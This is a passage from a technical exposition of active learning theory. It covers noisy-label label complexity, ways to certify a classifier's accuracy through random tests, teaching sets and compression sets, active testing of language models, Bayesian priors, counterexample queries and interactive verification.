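If the two errors differ by only 0.001, the coin comes up +1 either 50.25% or 49.75% of the time. The active learner then needs about 108,000 labels and the passive learner about 540,000. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies both numbers by a hundred, so active learning still needs a fifth as many labels. In the noise-free threshold problem, the same change in ε would add three or four labels to binary search.

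In general, if the disputed region has probability 2β and the two errors differ by ε, the coin's probability of +1 is ε/(4β) away from 1/2. Detecting a bias of that size takes on the order of β²/ε² tosses. No choice of examples avoids this lower bound, which is due to Kääriäinen. According to *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021), he used it to show that active learning can't avoid the 1/ε² dependence of passive learning when the noise is arbitrary. So no guarantee that holds for all noise can grow only with log(1/ε).

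The passive learner in this example needs on the order of β/ε² labels, about 1/β times the lower bound. The bound therefore allows a saving, and for two classifiers the active learner achieves it.

### Noise that leaves larger savings possible

The coin took many flips to judge because it was almost fair. If the expert instead gives the wrong label 20% of the time on every example, independently each time, the learner can still achieve exponential savings for thresholds. At each step of the binary search, it requests the labels of 15 points very near the middle and follows the majority. The majority is wrong about 0.4% of the time, so ten steps all succeed with a probability of about 96%. The learner then finds the threshold to within about 0.001 using 150 labels. With 19 labels at each of 20 steps, or 380 in total, it can find the threshold to within one millionth.

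If the expert is wrong 45% of the time, each step takes about 660 labels instead of 15. The total still grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

Hanneke conjectured in 2012 that activizers, which convert any passive learner into a better active one, exist for noisy labels too. Yang and Hanneke proved this in 2013 for uniform classification noise, where the expert gives the wrong label with the same probability on every example. Their result covers every class of finite VC dimension, as the noise-free theorem does. But real noise is rarely uniform; people who label pictures, for example, make more mistakes on blurry ones.

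Under bounded noise, the expert's error rate can vary between examples but never exceeds some b < 1/2. The worst-case savings from active learning then depend on the star number. This is the size of the largest set of points on which some classifier can be matched, for each point, with another classifier in the class that disagrees with it only at that point. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* finds savings, apart from logarithmic factors, if the star number is well below (1 − 2b)d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. Without noise, it only has to be well below d/ε. Thresholds have a star number of 2 and easily meet both conditions. Intervals meet neither because their star number is infinite. In any finite set of points, each point can be covered by a tiny interval that differs from the empty interval only at that point.

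Tsybakov noise also allows labels that are almost fair coin tosses, as long as few examples have them. The share of examples whose probability of being labeled +1 is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α is between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 0, the more such examples there can be.

In the coin argument, a coin with bias t causes the most excess error when it labels as many examples as the condition allows, which is a share of roughly t^(α/(1−α)). The excess error is then about t times this share, or t^(1/(1−α)). Setting this equal to ε gives a bias of ε^(1−α), which takes about 1/ε^(2−2α) labels to detect. Only a share ε^α of the examples have this bias, so a passive learner needs about 1/ε^(2−α) labels. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.001, the two label counts are about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

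Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved that the best guarantee for passive learning is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) for every class of finite VC dimension d. Their proof closed a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds that had been open for twenty years. This rate is the baseline that active learning has to beat. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* had already shown that, under Tsybakov noise, the worst-case label complexity of active learning is always asymptotically smaller than that of passive learning.

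### Twenty years with an extra factor

These results assume a limit on the noise. For arbitrary noise, earlier bounds for active learners had a leading term of roughly θdβ²/ε², ignoring logarithms, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. The passive bound is about dβ/ε², so active learning had a proven advantage only when θ was well below 1/β.

In these bounds, θ depends only on distances r of about β or more, so it can't be much larger than 1/β. But it can reach 1/β, for instance when the best interval is empty, and the two bounds are then the same. With β = 0.1, θ then adds a factor of 10, which cancels the whole saving.

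Hanneke remarked in 2012 that every agnostic bound published by then also held for self-verifying learners, which stop on their own once they can guarantee the requested accuracy. Without noise, many problems that were hopeless for self-verifying learners had become easy once this guarantee was no longer required. Nobody knew whether dropping it would also help when labels were noisy.

### A saving for every class

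The extra factor turned out to be unnecessary. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, gave an algorithm whose leading term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to β, for every concept class. Since the passive leading term is of order β(d + log(1/δ))/ε², the active one is of order

β²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

This depends on β and ε in the same way as Kääriäinen's lower bound, so the gap between the two kinds of learner that appears in the coin example exists in every class.

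The table compares the two leading terms for intervals, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The VC dimension d is 2, so d + ln(1/δ) is about 5. The table omits the constants, which may differ between the two bounds.

| Best-in-class error β | Passive leading term | Active leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.03 | 150,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 |

The factor of 5 in the first row is small enough that constants could cancel it at any practical budget. They are less likely to cancel the factor of 33 in the second row.

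The last row is misleading because five labels are not enough. The full bound also has lower-order terms, which grow more slowly as ε shrinks but matter most when β is small. When β = 0, there is no noise, and any learner needs at least about 1,000 labels, up to a constant, to handle every interval at ε = 0.001. The lower-order terms for intervals must therefore be at least that large. Passive learning needs about 5,000 labels in that row, so the worst-case advantage largely disappears as β approaches ε.

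For classes like intervals, the guaranteed saving is therefore largest at intermediate noise levels. The factor 1/β is small when β is large, and the lower-order terms dominate when β is close to ε.

### Setting the noisy region aside

The older algorithms request labels throughout the region of disagreement, even when any two remaining classifiers differ on only a small part of it. This is why the bound depends on θ.

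Hanneke and colleagues, who use a similar strategy for Tsybakov noise, describe the 2025 algorithm as adaptively isolating the regions of high variance. Their own version works in rounds:

1. Keep only the classifiers whose error on a sample is close to the lowest.
2. Look for two survivors that have almost the same error but disagree on a fairly large region. At every disputed point with a given label, exactly one of them is wrong, so each must be wrong on about half of the region. Set this region aside.
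3. Repeat step 2 until no such pair remains. Any two survivors now almost agree on the rest of the data.
4. Go back to step 1 within the region that was set aside, with a stricter standard for what counts as noisy.

Comparing classifiers takes few labels on the part where they almost agree, because most labels there cannot affect the result. Most of the difficulty is in the part set aside, where an active learner can request labels directly instead of waiting for random examples to fall there, as a passive learner must.

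This difficult part is small when error is low. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 3% of the data can disagree on at most 6% of it. Estimating a difference of ε within a share p of the data takes about p²/ε² labels if the learner picks its examples from that share, and about p/ε² if it draws them from all the data. When p is proportional to β, these give the leading terms, β²/ε² for active learning and β/ε² for passive learning.

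### What "always better" means here

Zhu writes that active learning gains nothing unless the noise is low. That is still true of the exponent, since the leading terms for active and passive learning both grow as 1/ε² when β is fixed. But Hanneke's theorem gives active learning a smaller factor in front of 1/ε². With β = 0.1, the leading term for active learning is about ten times smaller than for passive learning at every ε, ignoring constant factors.

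The noise-free theorem guarantees a saving that grows without limit, but only when the target is fixed, and the saving begins at a point the learner can't identify. The 2025 guarantee is uniform, so for a given β the same bound covers every distribution, including the worst one for each ε.

Because the bound is uniform, the learner keeps its certificate. As in the noise-free case, it can calculate in advance how many labels guarantee an excess error of at most ε, provided it knows the constants and an upper bound on β. If it doesn't know β, it can get an upper bound of the right size from a random sample of order d/β labels, ignoring logarithms. Hanneke and colleagues note, however, that the user must choose δ before the algorithm starts.

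So a better algorithm achieved the improvement that had been missing for twenty years, without dropping the certificate. However, the certificate covers only the excess error. A classifier whose error is guaranteed to be within 0.001 of the best may still be wrong on 20% of the data, and checking this requires separate test labels.

### One fixed distribution

Kääriäinen's lower bound uses a coin chosen after ε is fixed, just as Dasgupta's used a narrower interval for each smaller ε. If the coin stays at 52.5% while the learner collects more labels, the difficulty soon disappears. After 10,000 tosses, the majority is wrong in fewer than one in a million runs.

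Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, worked out how fast the excess error of a passive learner can fall when the distribution is fixed in this way. For finite classes, such as the one in the coin example, it falls exponentially. Infinite classes fall into three groups, depending on the same infinite trees as in the noise-free case:

- If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is almost exponential. Thresholds on whole numbers are an example.
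- If it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)), and no faster rate holds for all distributions. Thresholds on the real line are in this group.
- If it has an infinite VCL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

For thresholds on the real line, noise slows passive learning from 1/n to o(n^(−1/2)), so it needs o(1/ε²) labels. To match the noise-free theorem, an active learner has to improve on this baseline by more than a constant factor of β. The theorems behind these passive rates don't give the corresponding rates for active learners. Yang and Hanneke's theorem gives a growing advantage on each fixed distribution, but only for uniform noise.

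### Letting the classifier abstain

Another way around the lower bound is to change the goal, which Zhu and Nowak argue active learning should consider because exponential savings are impossible in general. In their *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, the classifier may decline to label an example, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss slightly below 1/2, the average error of a random guess.

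In the coin example, suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.45 per example. About 1,540 labels from the disputed region are enough to estimate the coin's probability of +1 to within 0.025, with 95% confidence. The classifier predicts the more likely label if the estimate is more than 0.025 away from 1/2, and abstains otherwise.

This rule does at least as well as the better of the two classifiers. If the coin's true bias is 0.05 or more, the estimate shows which way the coin leans. If the bias is smaller, even the better classifier is wrong on more than 45% of the region, so the penalty for abstaining is smaller. If the learner predicts anyway, it picks the right side, because the estimate can't be off by enough to point the wrong way.

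The number 1,540 doesn't depend on ε. Without abstention, the learner needed about 108,000 labels at ε = 0.001 and used most of them to settle a question that hardly affected the error.

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* proves that if abstaining incurs a loss slightly below 1/2, exponential savings are possible whenever they are possible in the corresponding noise-free problem, with no assumption about the noise. Zhu and Nowak gave a computationally efficient algorithm for which the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and which abstains only where the two labels are almost equally likely.

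The saving depends on the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.495 instead of 0.45, the same rule needs about 154,000 labels, because it has to detect a bias ten times smaller. When the classifier abstains, the user gets no answer on the disputed 20% of the data, so the method suits a task where someone else can decide those cases.

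## What does it cost to certify a classifier's accuracy?

One way to certify a classifier is to test it on fresh random examples. This works for any classifier, but it takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. The other way is to rule out every classifier that differs much from the one the learner returned, which can take a handful of labels or a thousand, depending on the target and the class.

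### A fresh random test

Suppose the learner has finished, and the expert labels n new random examples. If the classifier's error rate is above ε, the chance that it gets all n right is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most δ, the user needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a flawless test on 299 examples certifies an error of at most 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes a flawless test on 2,995 examples.

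This formula doesn't depend on the concept class or the training method, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a threshold classifier. The test examples must come from the same distribution the classifier will face, and the user must finalize the classifier before seeing the test labels.

The test requires more labels if the classifier makes mistakes. To certify an error of 0.1% with one mistake in the sample, the user needs about 4,700 labels instead of 2,995. With two mistakes the user needs about 6,300, and with ten about 17,000. Mistakes are likely unless the true error is well below ε. A classifier with an error of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of classifying 2,995 examples without a mistake. To have a 95% chance of certifying that classifier at 0.1%, the user needs to plan for about 31,000 labels and allow up to 22 mistakes.

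Certifying accuracy takes even more labels when the labels are noisy. Suppose the expert gives the wrong label 5% of the time, at random. A perfect classifier then disagrees with the expert on 5% of the test, and a classifier with an error of 0.1% disagrees on 5.09%. Telling the two apart by their disagreement rates takes about 159,000 labels, even if the user knows the expert's error rate exactly.

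Measuring a failure rate also takes more test cases than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation n ≈ p/s² for the number of test cases needed to estimate a small failure rate p with a standard error of s. If a system fails once in 100,000 cases, estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes ten million test cases.

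These numbers assume that the user chooses the size of the test in advance. If the user keeps running new 2,995-label tests until the classifier makes no errors on one, a classifier with an error of just over 0.1% has a better than even chance of passing within 14 tests. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using confidence sequences, which are error bounds that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. A simpler remedy is to divide δ among the planned tests.

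### When the test cancels the savings

Suppose the class is again at most two intervals, and the target is the single interval from 0.2 to 0.5. A learner that guesses there is only one interval needs about 31 labels to get its error below 0.001. The test then takes 2,995 labels, which is more than passive learning would need to find the interval.

Any active learner that relies on a random test to certify its accuracy needs at least ln(1/δ)/ε labels in total, so the total can't be o(1/ε), however slowly the learner's own label complexity grows. Passive learning doesn't have this problem because it has usually used about 1/ε labels already. Balcan and colleagues note that its plain and verifiable label complexities are often the same up to a constant.

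But the test cancels only the part of the saving that grows as ε shrinks. The best passive guarantee, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, grows with the VC dimension d, while the number of labels the test needs doesn't depend on d. For a class with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the passive guarantee is of order 100,000 labels and the test takes 299. If an active learner can find a good classifier with 5,000 labels, the test adds little to the total. For intervals, where d is 2, the test uses most of the labels.

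### Why the learner's own labels are not a test

A classifier's accuracy on labels the learner has already queried can't replace a separate test. Binary search for a threshold shows why. At each step, the learner guesses that the threshold is in the middle of the remaining gap and queries a point there. Its prediction for that point is right about half the time, even though each step halves its true error. The final threshold fits all 14 labels. So the learner's accuracy on those labels is about 50% if we score each prediction before seeing the label, and 100% if we score the final classifier. We can't infer from either figure that the true error is around 0.0001.

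Many practical learners request labels where they are least certain. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that testing on these points will probably overestimate the error, since they tend to be harder than average. Scoring the final classifier on its own training labels is biased toward underestimating it. In both cases, the user has to correct for how the learner chose its points.

### Teaching sets

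CAL uses the second route. In the realizable case, the target is one of the classifiers that fit the labels. So if all of those classifiers are within ε of the one the learner returns, the returned classifier has error at most ε.

To see how many labels this takes, imagine a teacher who knows the target and wants to convince someone who doesn't. A teaching set is the smallest set of labelled points that leaves only classifiers within ε of the target. With evenly spread data and ε = 0.001:

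- For a threshold at 0.37, the teacher shows a −1 at 0.3695 and a +1 at 0.3705. Every threshold that fits lies between them, so two labels are enough.
- For the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, the teacher needs four labels, a −1 and a +1 at each end.
- For the empty interval, the teacher needs the same 999 evenly spaced −1s as a learner that is never allowed to be wrong.

A learner can't certify its accuracy with many fewer labels than the teacher uses. For its certificate never to be wrong, every classifier that fits the labels must be within ε of the one it returns. Any two such classifiers are then within 2ε of each other, so the labels must include a teaching set for 2ε. As we saw, allowing a small chance of failure barely changes this for the empty interval.

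The learner may need many more labels than the teacher, because it has to find the right points. An interval of width 0.002 has a teaching set of four points, but the learner needs about 1,500 random labels to find a point inside it. If the interval is empty, the learner has the right answer from the start and needs labels only to prove it.

When the class allows two intervals, the teacher needs eight labels for a target with two intervals, but about 1,000 for a target with one, to rule out possible extra intervals and gaps.

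### The star number

The star number from the discussion of noise is also the worst-case size of a teaching set when every point matters, however small its probability. It counts the points in a star, where each point has a rival classifier that only that point's label can rule out. A teacher limited to these points therefore has to show all of them.

Conversely, a set of labelled points is a star if each label rules out some classifier that the other labels allow. That classifier differs from the target at that label's point and agrees with it at all the others. So if the star number is s, we can always cut a labelled sample down to at most s labels without losing any information about the target.

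The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* works out an intermediate case, the class of intervals of width at least w on a line from 0 to 1, whose star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.1, it is between 20 and 22. The points of the star can be just over w/2 apart, because an interval of width w centred on one of them then contains none of the others.

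The same paper proves that without noise, the number of labels needed in the worst case is at least of order min(s, 1/ε) and at most of order s × log(1/ε). The upper bound holds for every distribution and target, so it also gives the learner a certificate. If the star number is finite, the number of labels needed for a certificate therefore grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε, whatever the target. If it is infinite, some combination of target and distribution, though not necessarily every one, forces any learner to use on the order of 1/ε labels. For example, the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 is easy to certify within the class of all intervals, even though that class has an infinite star number.

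### Compressing the labels

The size of the version space compression set is a better measure for a particular target and distribution. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, define this set as the smallest subset of a labelled sample that rules out the same classifiers as the whole sample.

Suppose we have 10,000 random labeled examples. For a threshold, only the highest point labeled −1 and the lowest point labeled +1 matter, so the sample compresses to two labels. For an interval of reasonable width, it compresses to four. For the empty interval, it doesn't compress at all, because if we drop any one label, a tiny interval around that point fits the remaining labels.

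The size of the compression set almost determines how many labels CAL requests. CAL must request at least as many labels as the set contains, because the labels it requests rule out the same classifiers as the full sample. Wiener and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, it doesn't request many more. They also show that it takes about this many labels until every remaining classifier is accurate, which is when CAL can issue a certificate.

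They give a formula for the region of disagreement as well. If m random labels compress to k, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the region's probability is at most

(10k ln(em/k) + 4 ln(2/δ))/m.

For an interval with k = 4 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.037, while the true value averages about 0.0004, so the constants are loose. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 0.0006. For the empty interval, k equals m and the bound exceeds 1, as it should, since the region of disagreement is almost the whole line.

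For flat boundaries, the number of labels needed to certify a classifier depends heavily on the data's distribution. Suppose the target labels everything +1 and the data lie in a plane. Any line that cuts off some of the examples also cuts off a corner of the smallest convex polygon around them, so the corners' labels rule out every such line. When the data lie on a circle, every example is a corner and the sample doesn't compress, but 10,000 examples from a Gaussian distribution typically have fewer than 20 corners. More generally, for mixtures of Gaussians in k dimensions whose coordinates are independent within each component, the compression set grows no faster than (log m)^(k−1), up to a constant that doesn't depend on the target. For these distributions, CAL can therefore certify any flat boundary with a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

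For axis-aligned rectangles with independent coordinates, Wiener and colleagues assume that the rectangle contains at least a fraction λ of the data. With probability 1 − δ, the sample compresses to at most (8k/λ) ln(8k/δ) labels, where k is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 920 labels, regardless of the sample's size.

All of this depends on the target being in the class and the expert making no mistakes. Otherwise, the remaining classifiers may agree closely with each other and still be wrong. A random test works even if the target or the classifier being tested is outside the class.

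### Testing where mistakes are likely

A random test uses most of its labels on examples the classifier gets right. Active testing instead favors examples where mistakes seem likely, then corrects for that choice with importance weighting. If the pool has N examples and the user draws example i with probability qᵢ, a mistake on that example counts as 1/(N × qᵢ) instead of 1. The average is then an unbiased estimate of the classifier's error rate on the pool, as long as every example has some chance of being drawn.

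Suppose a classifier has an error of 1%, and 90% of its mistakes fall in a suspicious 5% of the data. We draw half of our test examples from the suspicious part and half from the rest. This overrepresents the suspicious part tenfold, so we count each mistake there as 0.1 and each mistake elsewhere as 1.9. In 1,000 labels, we expect about 90 mistakes from the suspicious part and about 0.5 from the rest, for a weighted total of about 10, which matches the 1% error. The estimate is as precise as one from about 3,700 labeled examples drawn at random from all the data.

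If our suspicion is wrong and all the mistakes are in the other 95%, the same scheme needs almost twice as many labels as random testing for the same precision, because the few mistakes we find each have a large weight.

In theory the gain has no limit. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best probabilities for drawing examples are proportional to each example's loss. When each answer is either right or wrong, that means drawing only the mistakes, and a single label would give the exact error rate. But to do this, we would have to know where all the mistakes are, so we would already know the error rate.

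In practice, a second model, the guide, usually supplies the guess. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated language models on sentiment, hate speech and similar tasks, using a guide that takes little compute to run. For the same number of labels, the squared error of the estimates was 32% lower on average than with random testing, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. The method failed in one case, where a strong guide kept picking mislabelled examples. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels.

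Other results are mixed:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that importance weighting didn't beat random testing when models wrote out their answers. The guide was sometimes confident about questions that the tested model got wrong, and those rare draws had huge weights. They instead sorted the questions into five groups by the guide's uncertainty and sampled randomly within each group, which saved 15% to 28% of the labels.
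- Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random testing beat plain importance weighting on two image tasks, probably because the guide predicted the losses badly. Subtracting a second model's predicted loss before weighting mostly fixed this.
- Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used earlier models' results to choose questions, and matched the precision of random testing with up to five times fewer.

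Kim and colleagues show that the number of tests needed depends heavily on whether a model's mistakes cluster. They gave language models arithmetic word problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and their method learned from early failures which values caused trouble. On one type of problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the same number, and the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. On another type, where the same model's failures were spread out, it needed almost as many runs as random sampling. The correct answers could be computed, so the method reduced model runs rather than labels, but the same statistics apply to labels.

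### When no region is more suspect than another

The version space can supply a guess that is certain to be right. In the realizable case, a classifier that fits all the labels can't be wrong outside the region of disagreement, so the user needs to test it only inside. If the region has probability Δ, an overall error of ε corresponds to an error of ε/Δ within it, and the zero-mistake formula becomes

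n ≈ Δ × ln(1/δ)/ε.

With Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, we only have to show that the classifier is wrong on at most 10% of the region. If the classifier predicts every sampled label correctly, that takes 29 labels instead of 2,995.

For the empty interval, Δ is close to 1 and the saving disappears. Sampling some parts of the line more heavily doesn't restore it. If we cut the line into 1,000 cells of equal width and assign each a probability of supplying the next test point, the probabilities add up to 1, so at least one cell has a chance of 1/1,000 or less on each draw. If the target is an interval that fills this cell, we need at least about 3,000 draws to find it 95% of the time. Changing the probabilities as labels come in doesn't help either, because every label is −1 until we hit the interval.

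Importance weighting can even produce a false certificate when every label in the test agrees with the classifier. The weighted error and its estimated spread are then both 0, so the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0 to 0. The theorem behind the intervals of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the spread stays positive, and it guarantees the stated confidence only as the number of labels grows. When Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million runs, they went back to the exact bound for a random sample, which is the zero-mistake formula. At their confidence level, it gave an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million.

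Testers are often in this position when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that direct sampling with the same number of labels would have found no failures in most of the models it tested.

### Labels to learn and labels to certify

The table gives approximate numbers for an error of 0.001 with 95% confidence and evenly spread data. The last column is the total for learning and certifying through the version space. A random test would add at least 2,995 labels in any row.

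| Target | Class | Teaching set | Labels to learn | Labels to learn and certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threshold at 0.37 | thresholds | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| interval of width 0.1 | intervals | 4 | 51 | 51 |
| interval of width 0.01 | intervals | 4 | 321 | 321 |
| empty interval | intervals | 999 | 0 | 900 to 1,000 |
| two separate intervals of width 0.1 | at most two intervals | 8 | 85 | 85 |
| interval from 0.2 to 0.5 | at most two intervals | 1,000 | 31, plus a fixed number to compare candidates | 1,000 |

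## What besides more labels lets a learner certify its accuracy?

Ruling out a narrow interval with labels alone takes many of them, but other evidence can help. Past experience may show that narrow intervals are rare, the expert may be able to answer a harder question than "what is the label of this example?", or a third party may already know the answer.

### Knowing how likely each target is

A prior is a probability distribution over targets. A company that trains a new classifier for each customer might estimate one from its earlier customers. *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning* (Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell, 2011) proved that a learner given the prior can determine when to stop and still need only o(1/ε) labels on average to reach an expected error of ε. This holds for every class of finite VC dimension, every data distribution and every prior. The expected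 error is an average over the data and over targets drawn from the prior.

A self-verifying learner without the prior can't match this. For intervals with evenly spread data, no such learner can use only o(1/ε) labels for every prior, even on average. Knowing the prior isn't enough either, since a passive learner that knows it still needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some problems, such as thresholds that are equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

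To show how the prior helps, Yang and colleagues describe a learner for intervals:

1. Request labels at 1/2, then at 1/4 and 3/4, then at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on.
2. If a label is +1, find the interval's two ends by binary search and stop.
3. As long as every label is −1, use the prior to calculate the target's average width given those labels. Once this is ε or less, stop and return "everything is −1".

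The average width is the right quantity to check because "everything is −1" is wrong exactly on the target interval.

Suppose the target is empty with probability 1/2 and otherwise has a random position and a width drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.001, a learner with this prior stops after 14 labels if they are all −1, whereas without a prior it would need about 900. For ε = 0.000001, the learner with the prior stops after about 460.

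The saving appears with any other prior too. If the target has width w > 0, the learner finds it within about 2/w labels, a number that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. If the target is empty, n evenly spaced labels are all −1 and leave only intervals narrower than about 1/n. The prior probability of a nonempty interval that narrow goes to zero as n grows, while the probability of the empty interval stays the same. The average width therefore becomes much smaller than 1/n and reaches ε while n is still much smaller than 1/ε.

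### Computing the label budget in advance

The general proof starts with an active learner that takes a fixed budget of n labels and ignores the prior. Hanneke had already constructed one whose expected error is o(1/n) for each target and at most c/n, with the same constant c for all targets. However, this learner has no way to determine how large a budget its target requires.

A learner can use the prior over targets to certify its accuracy. For any label budget, we can average the original learner's expected error over all targets, weighted by their prior probabilities. Let n* be the smallest budget for which this average is at most ε. The new learner runs the original one with n* labels and stops.

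The budget n* needed to bring the average error down to ε is o(1/ε), because the average error at budget n is o(1/n). For each target, n times the error goes to zero as n grows, and it never exceeds c. When n is large, this product is noticeably above zero only for a set of targets with small total probability, and these add at most c times that probability to the average product. The average product therefore also goes to zero.

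Calculating n* takes no labels. A program can draw targets from the prior, run the learner on simulated answers and record its errors. If the data distribution is unknown, a sample of order (1/ε²) log(1/ε) unlabelled examples can stand in for it.

The earlier interval learner, which labels random points and then runs two binary searches, illustrates this calculation. With the prior above, 30 random labels miss the target often enough to add about 0.0005 to the average error. The binary searches use another 24 labels and add at most 0.00025. A budget of 54 labels therefore guarantees an average error below 0.001, and the learner can compute this guarantee before the expert labels anything.

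### What an average guarantees

This certificate is weaker than the ones in earlier sections, which had to hold with a stated probability for every target. After the 14 −1s, the target is still a nonempty interval about 3.5% of the time. Its average width is then about 0.026, so the learner's error is about 26 times the certified average of 0.001. In general, an average error of 0.001 guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.02 for at most 5% of targets.

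If the prior is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too. Suppose the target is empty half the time, as before, but the nonempty intervals all have width 0.01. Such an interval avoids all 14 points about 86% of the time, so the average error after 14 labels of −1 is about 0.0046. A learner would see the same labels if the prior were right.

Even a correct prior may reduce the number of labels only slightly. Suppose the target has a 10% chance of being one of 1,024 equally likely intervals of width 1/1,024. To reach an average error of about 0.00005, a learner has to find the interval in roughly half of those cases, which takes on the order of 100 labels on average. Yang and colleagues combine infinitely many widths in this way to show that, for any rate that is o(1/ε), some prior over intervals requires more labels than that rate.

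Query by Committee is an earlier self-verifying method that uses a prior. For each example, it draws two classifiers at random from those that fit the labels so far, weighted by the prior, and requests the label if they disagree. It stops once the classifiers have agreed on enough examples in a row. Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby showed in 1997 that it needs on the order of (d/g) log(1/ε) labels if each requested label provides at least g bits of information about the target on average. g is a constant for flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere when the prior and the data are both nearly uniform.

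The condition on g is hard to meet. In the interval problem, once the learner has seen many −1 labels, the next label is almost certain to be −1 whichever point it queries, so each label provides very little information. Yang and colleagues note that for some classes of finite VC dimension, Query by Committee requests more than order 1/ε labels.

### Asking the expert for a counterexample

An expert can often do more than label examples. Someone building a hate speech filter could label thousands of random posts without seeing any hate speech, but could quickly find examples with a web search. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues turn this ability to find examples into a second kind of query, called Search. The learner shows the expert a set of classifiers, and the expert returns a correctly labelled example that all of them get wrong, or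 replies that there is none.

Suppose the set contains only the hypothesis that every point is −1. A counterexample is then a point inside the target interval, and two binary searches can find the interval's ends. If the expert replies that there is no counterexample, the target is the empty interval, and that one answer replaces about 900 labels.

Search also helps with richer classes, where the learner doesn't know which subclass contains the target. Beygelzimer and colleagues' algorithm, Larch, starts with the simplest subclass and moves to a more complex one only when a counterexample forces it to. Take the class of at most two intervals, with the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 as the target:

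1. Larch begins with "everything is −1". The expert returns a counterexample, say 0.4, which is +1.
2. Larch moves to single intervals that contain 0.4 and uses CAL to locate the two ends with ordinary labels.
3. It asks for an example that all the surviving single intervals get wrong. This would have to be a point in a second interval or in a gap within the first.
4. The expert replies that there is none. After repeating steps 2 and 3 with increasing precision, Larch returns one of the survivors.

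To certify its accuracy, the learner uses CAL's labels to bound the error where the surviving classifiers disagree, and the expert's reply to show that they are right where they all agree. Without Search, it needed about 1,000 labels to certify this target.

For a target with k intervals, Larch makes at most about k + log₂(1/ε) Search queries, or about 11 for one interval and ε = 0.001. The number of ordinary labels it uses grows with k and otherwise only as a power of log(1/ε).

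Beygelzimer and colleagues have the expert refute a whole set of classifiers because a counterexample to just one may be uninformative. If the learner's interval ends at 0.499 and the expert returns 0.4995, the learner can correct that endpoint slightly but doesn't find out whether there is another interval elsewhere.

They also assume that the label of a counterexample is always right, even when ordinary labels are noisy. This is reasonable, since the expert can choose a clear-cut case. It's harder to justify trusting the expert's answer that no counterexample exists. An editor who searches for an hour and finds no missed hate speech hasn't shown that none was missed. If the expert overlooks counterexamples that make up a share p of the data, the classifier's error can exceed the certified bound by as much as p. A certificate of 0.001 therefore requires a nearly complete search, and checking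 its completeness with random labels would again take about 1/ε labels.

### Help from an untrusted prover

A client might buy a classifier from a company that has more data and computing power, and want to check it without repeating the learning. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A verifier with few labels exchanges messages with a prover, then accepts a classifier or rejects the prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in the class. If the prover lies, the probability that the verifier accepts a worse classifier must be at most δ, however much computing power the prover has.

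Goldwasser and colleagues regard verification as trivial in the realizable case, because the verifier can test the proposed classifier on random labelled examples. This saves labels for a verifier who would otherwise learn passively, but an active learner often needs more labels for the test than for learning.

If the verifier can choose which examples the expert labels, a prover can also act as the teacher from the previous section. The prover names the points of a teaching set and the expert labels them, so an interval of width 0.002 takes four labels instead of about 1,500. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, because the expert's labels rule out the other intervals.

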